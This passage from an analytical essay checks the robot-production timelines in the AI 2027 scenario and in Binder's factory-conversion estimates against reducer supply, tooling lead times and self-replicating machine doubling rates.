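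In the race ending of *AI 2027*, special zones open around the middle of 2028, and production reaches a million robots a month by the end of the year. After 26 weeks, a plant with priority would be six weeks into its ramp-up. If output doubled six times during the ramp-up, from about 80 robots a week to 5,000, the plant would be making about 1,600 a month at the six-week point. Making a million a month would take about 620 such plants, but the world's car production would fill only about 350.

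With capable robots from the start, each plant would make nearly 16,000 a month by then, and 64 plants would be enough. Reducer output would still have to grow 24-fold in half a year, doubling every 5.7 weeks. That is almost four times as fast as synthetic rubber output grew during the war.

The forecast looks more plausible if the work starts before the zones open. In *AI 2027* the AI is already superintelligent in December 2027, so it could have designed the robots and ordered the tooling six months earlier. With 52 weeks and priority over all other toolmaking, about half of the 46 plants would have reached full output by the end of 2028, bringing production to half a million robots a month. That would still require 12 times today's supply of reducers. Simple robots with few gears could lower this to three times, which is achievable. The forecast is therefore roughly double what an early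 start and simple robots would allow, and far too high for humanoids if the work begins in mid-2028.

The slowdown ending allows even less time. A priority plant that started in February 2028 would only be finishing its first saleable robot by midyear, so nearly all of the million units a month would have to be other machines.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also make a more general estimate that conversion would go five times faster than in the Second World War, and this holds up better for one plant. Chrysler's tank factory took 28 months to reach its record output. The planner is 3.4 times faster than Chrysler with priority and 4.5 times faster with robots, but it starts with an existing building, while Chrysler had to build its factory first.

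Binder assumes that advanced AI would cut the delay between building a plant and running it properly to about a third. In the new schedule, debugging is 2.5 times faster with the planner alone, 3.3 times faster with priority and 5 times faster with robots. If start-up includes the ramp-up, it falls from 46 weeks to 28, 19 or 14 in those three cases, making it 1.6 to 3.3 times faster.

The assumption is therefore reasonable for a robot assembly line if parts arrive on time. But Binder applies it mainly to nineteen other industries, including metals, refining, cement, chips and electric power. Delays in those industries include drying out furnace linings and conditioning catalysts, which have little in common with debugging a gripper. Binder does set physical minimums for such steps, but the evidence from robot lines neither confirms nor contradicts threefold savings in those industries.

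### Could a superintelligence invent faster processes?

All of these limits depend on casting iron, cutting steel, meshing gears and wearing them out in tests. Someone who expects much from superintelligence can object that people a few centuries ago would have calculated the fastest possible sea voyage from the speed of sailing ships. The reply to Todd says there is no good way to set an upper limit on what might happen, and mentions molecular machines that build things atom by atom.

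Living things show that much faster reproduction is physically possible. Fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days. *AI 2027* points out that insects and plants often double within weeks, even though each has to carry everything it needs to reproduce, while a robot economy could divide the work among specialised machines. Forethought treats nanotechnology as the last of three stages, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. Some of its readers ask why a superintelligence would go through the first two, and one suspects it could start making nanotechnology in a single laboratory within days.

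A less exotic proposal is to shrink ordinary machines. The engineer who suggested this calculates that a machine shop a fifth of normal size could double itself in about five weeks and later make full-sized goods.

To replace the present processes, a new one would need to form strong housings without dies, make gears and bearings accurate to a few micrometres, and produce motors, magnets and electronics, all fast enough for 5,000 robots a week. If it did only some of this, the factory would still have to wait for the remaining parts. Fruit flies make none of these parts, so they are evidence about speed but not about whether a fast-growing system could produce a robot joint.

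Existing tools would also have to make the first new machines. Unlike BYD's mask machines, these would have no proven design to follow, so they would need trials. If the first parts took three weeks and the planner then needed three rounds of one week of building and two weeks of testing, the first machine would work after 12 weeks. If a plant needed 1,000 machines and each could make copies of itself, reaching that number from the first one would take ten doublings.

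| Time for the new machines to double | 1,000 machines ready after |
|---|---|
| 5 weeks (the small machine shop) | 62 weeks |
| 1 week | 22 weeks |
| 2 days (fruit flies) | 15 weeks |

Toolmakers can supply ordinary equipment to one priority plant in 8 weeks, so even machines that multiplied as fast as fruit flies would arrive too late to speed up the first conversion. They would matter much more across the industry, because toolmakers need 48 weeks to equip 46 plants. Machines that doubled in number every week could overtake the toolmakers in the first year. Machines that doubled every five weeks could do so too if toolmakers built the first 32 instead of only one, since this would save five doublings, or 25 weeks.

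The result depends heavily on how many rounds of trials the first machine needs. If a superintelligence could design the machine correctly from known physics, one round might be enough. With ten rounds, the first machine would take 33 weeks, and by then a conventional plant with priority would be almost at full output. Nobody has a design to test, so there is little evidence about how many rounds would be needed. The number is more uncertain for molecular machines, which would have to work with parts that nobody has made, than for a small lathe.

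A new process would also make the life test necessary again, because gears made from a new material or by a new method have no record. The company could limit this problem by using the new process only for parts whose failure does little harm.
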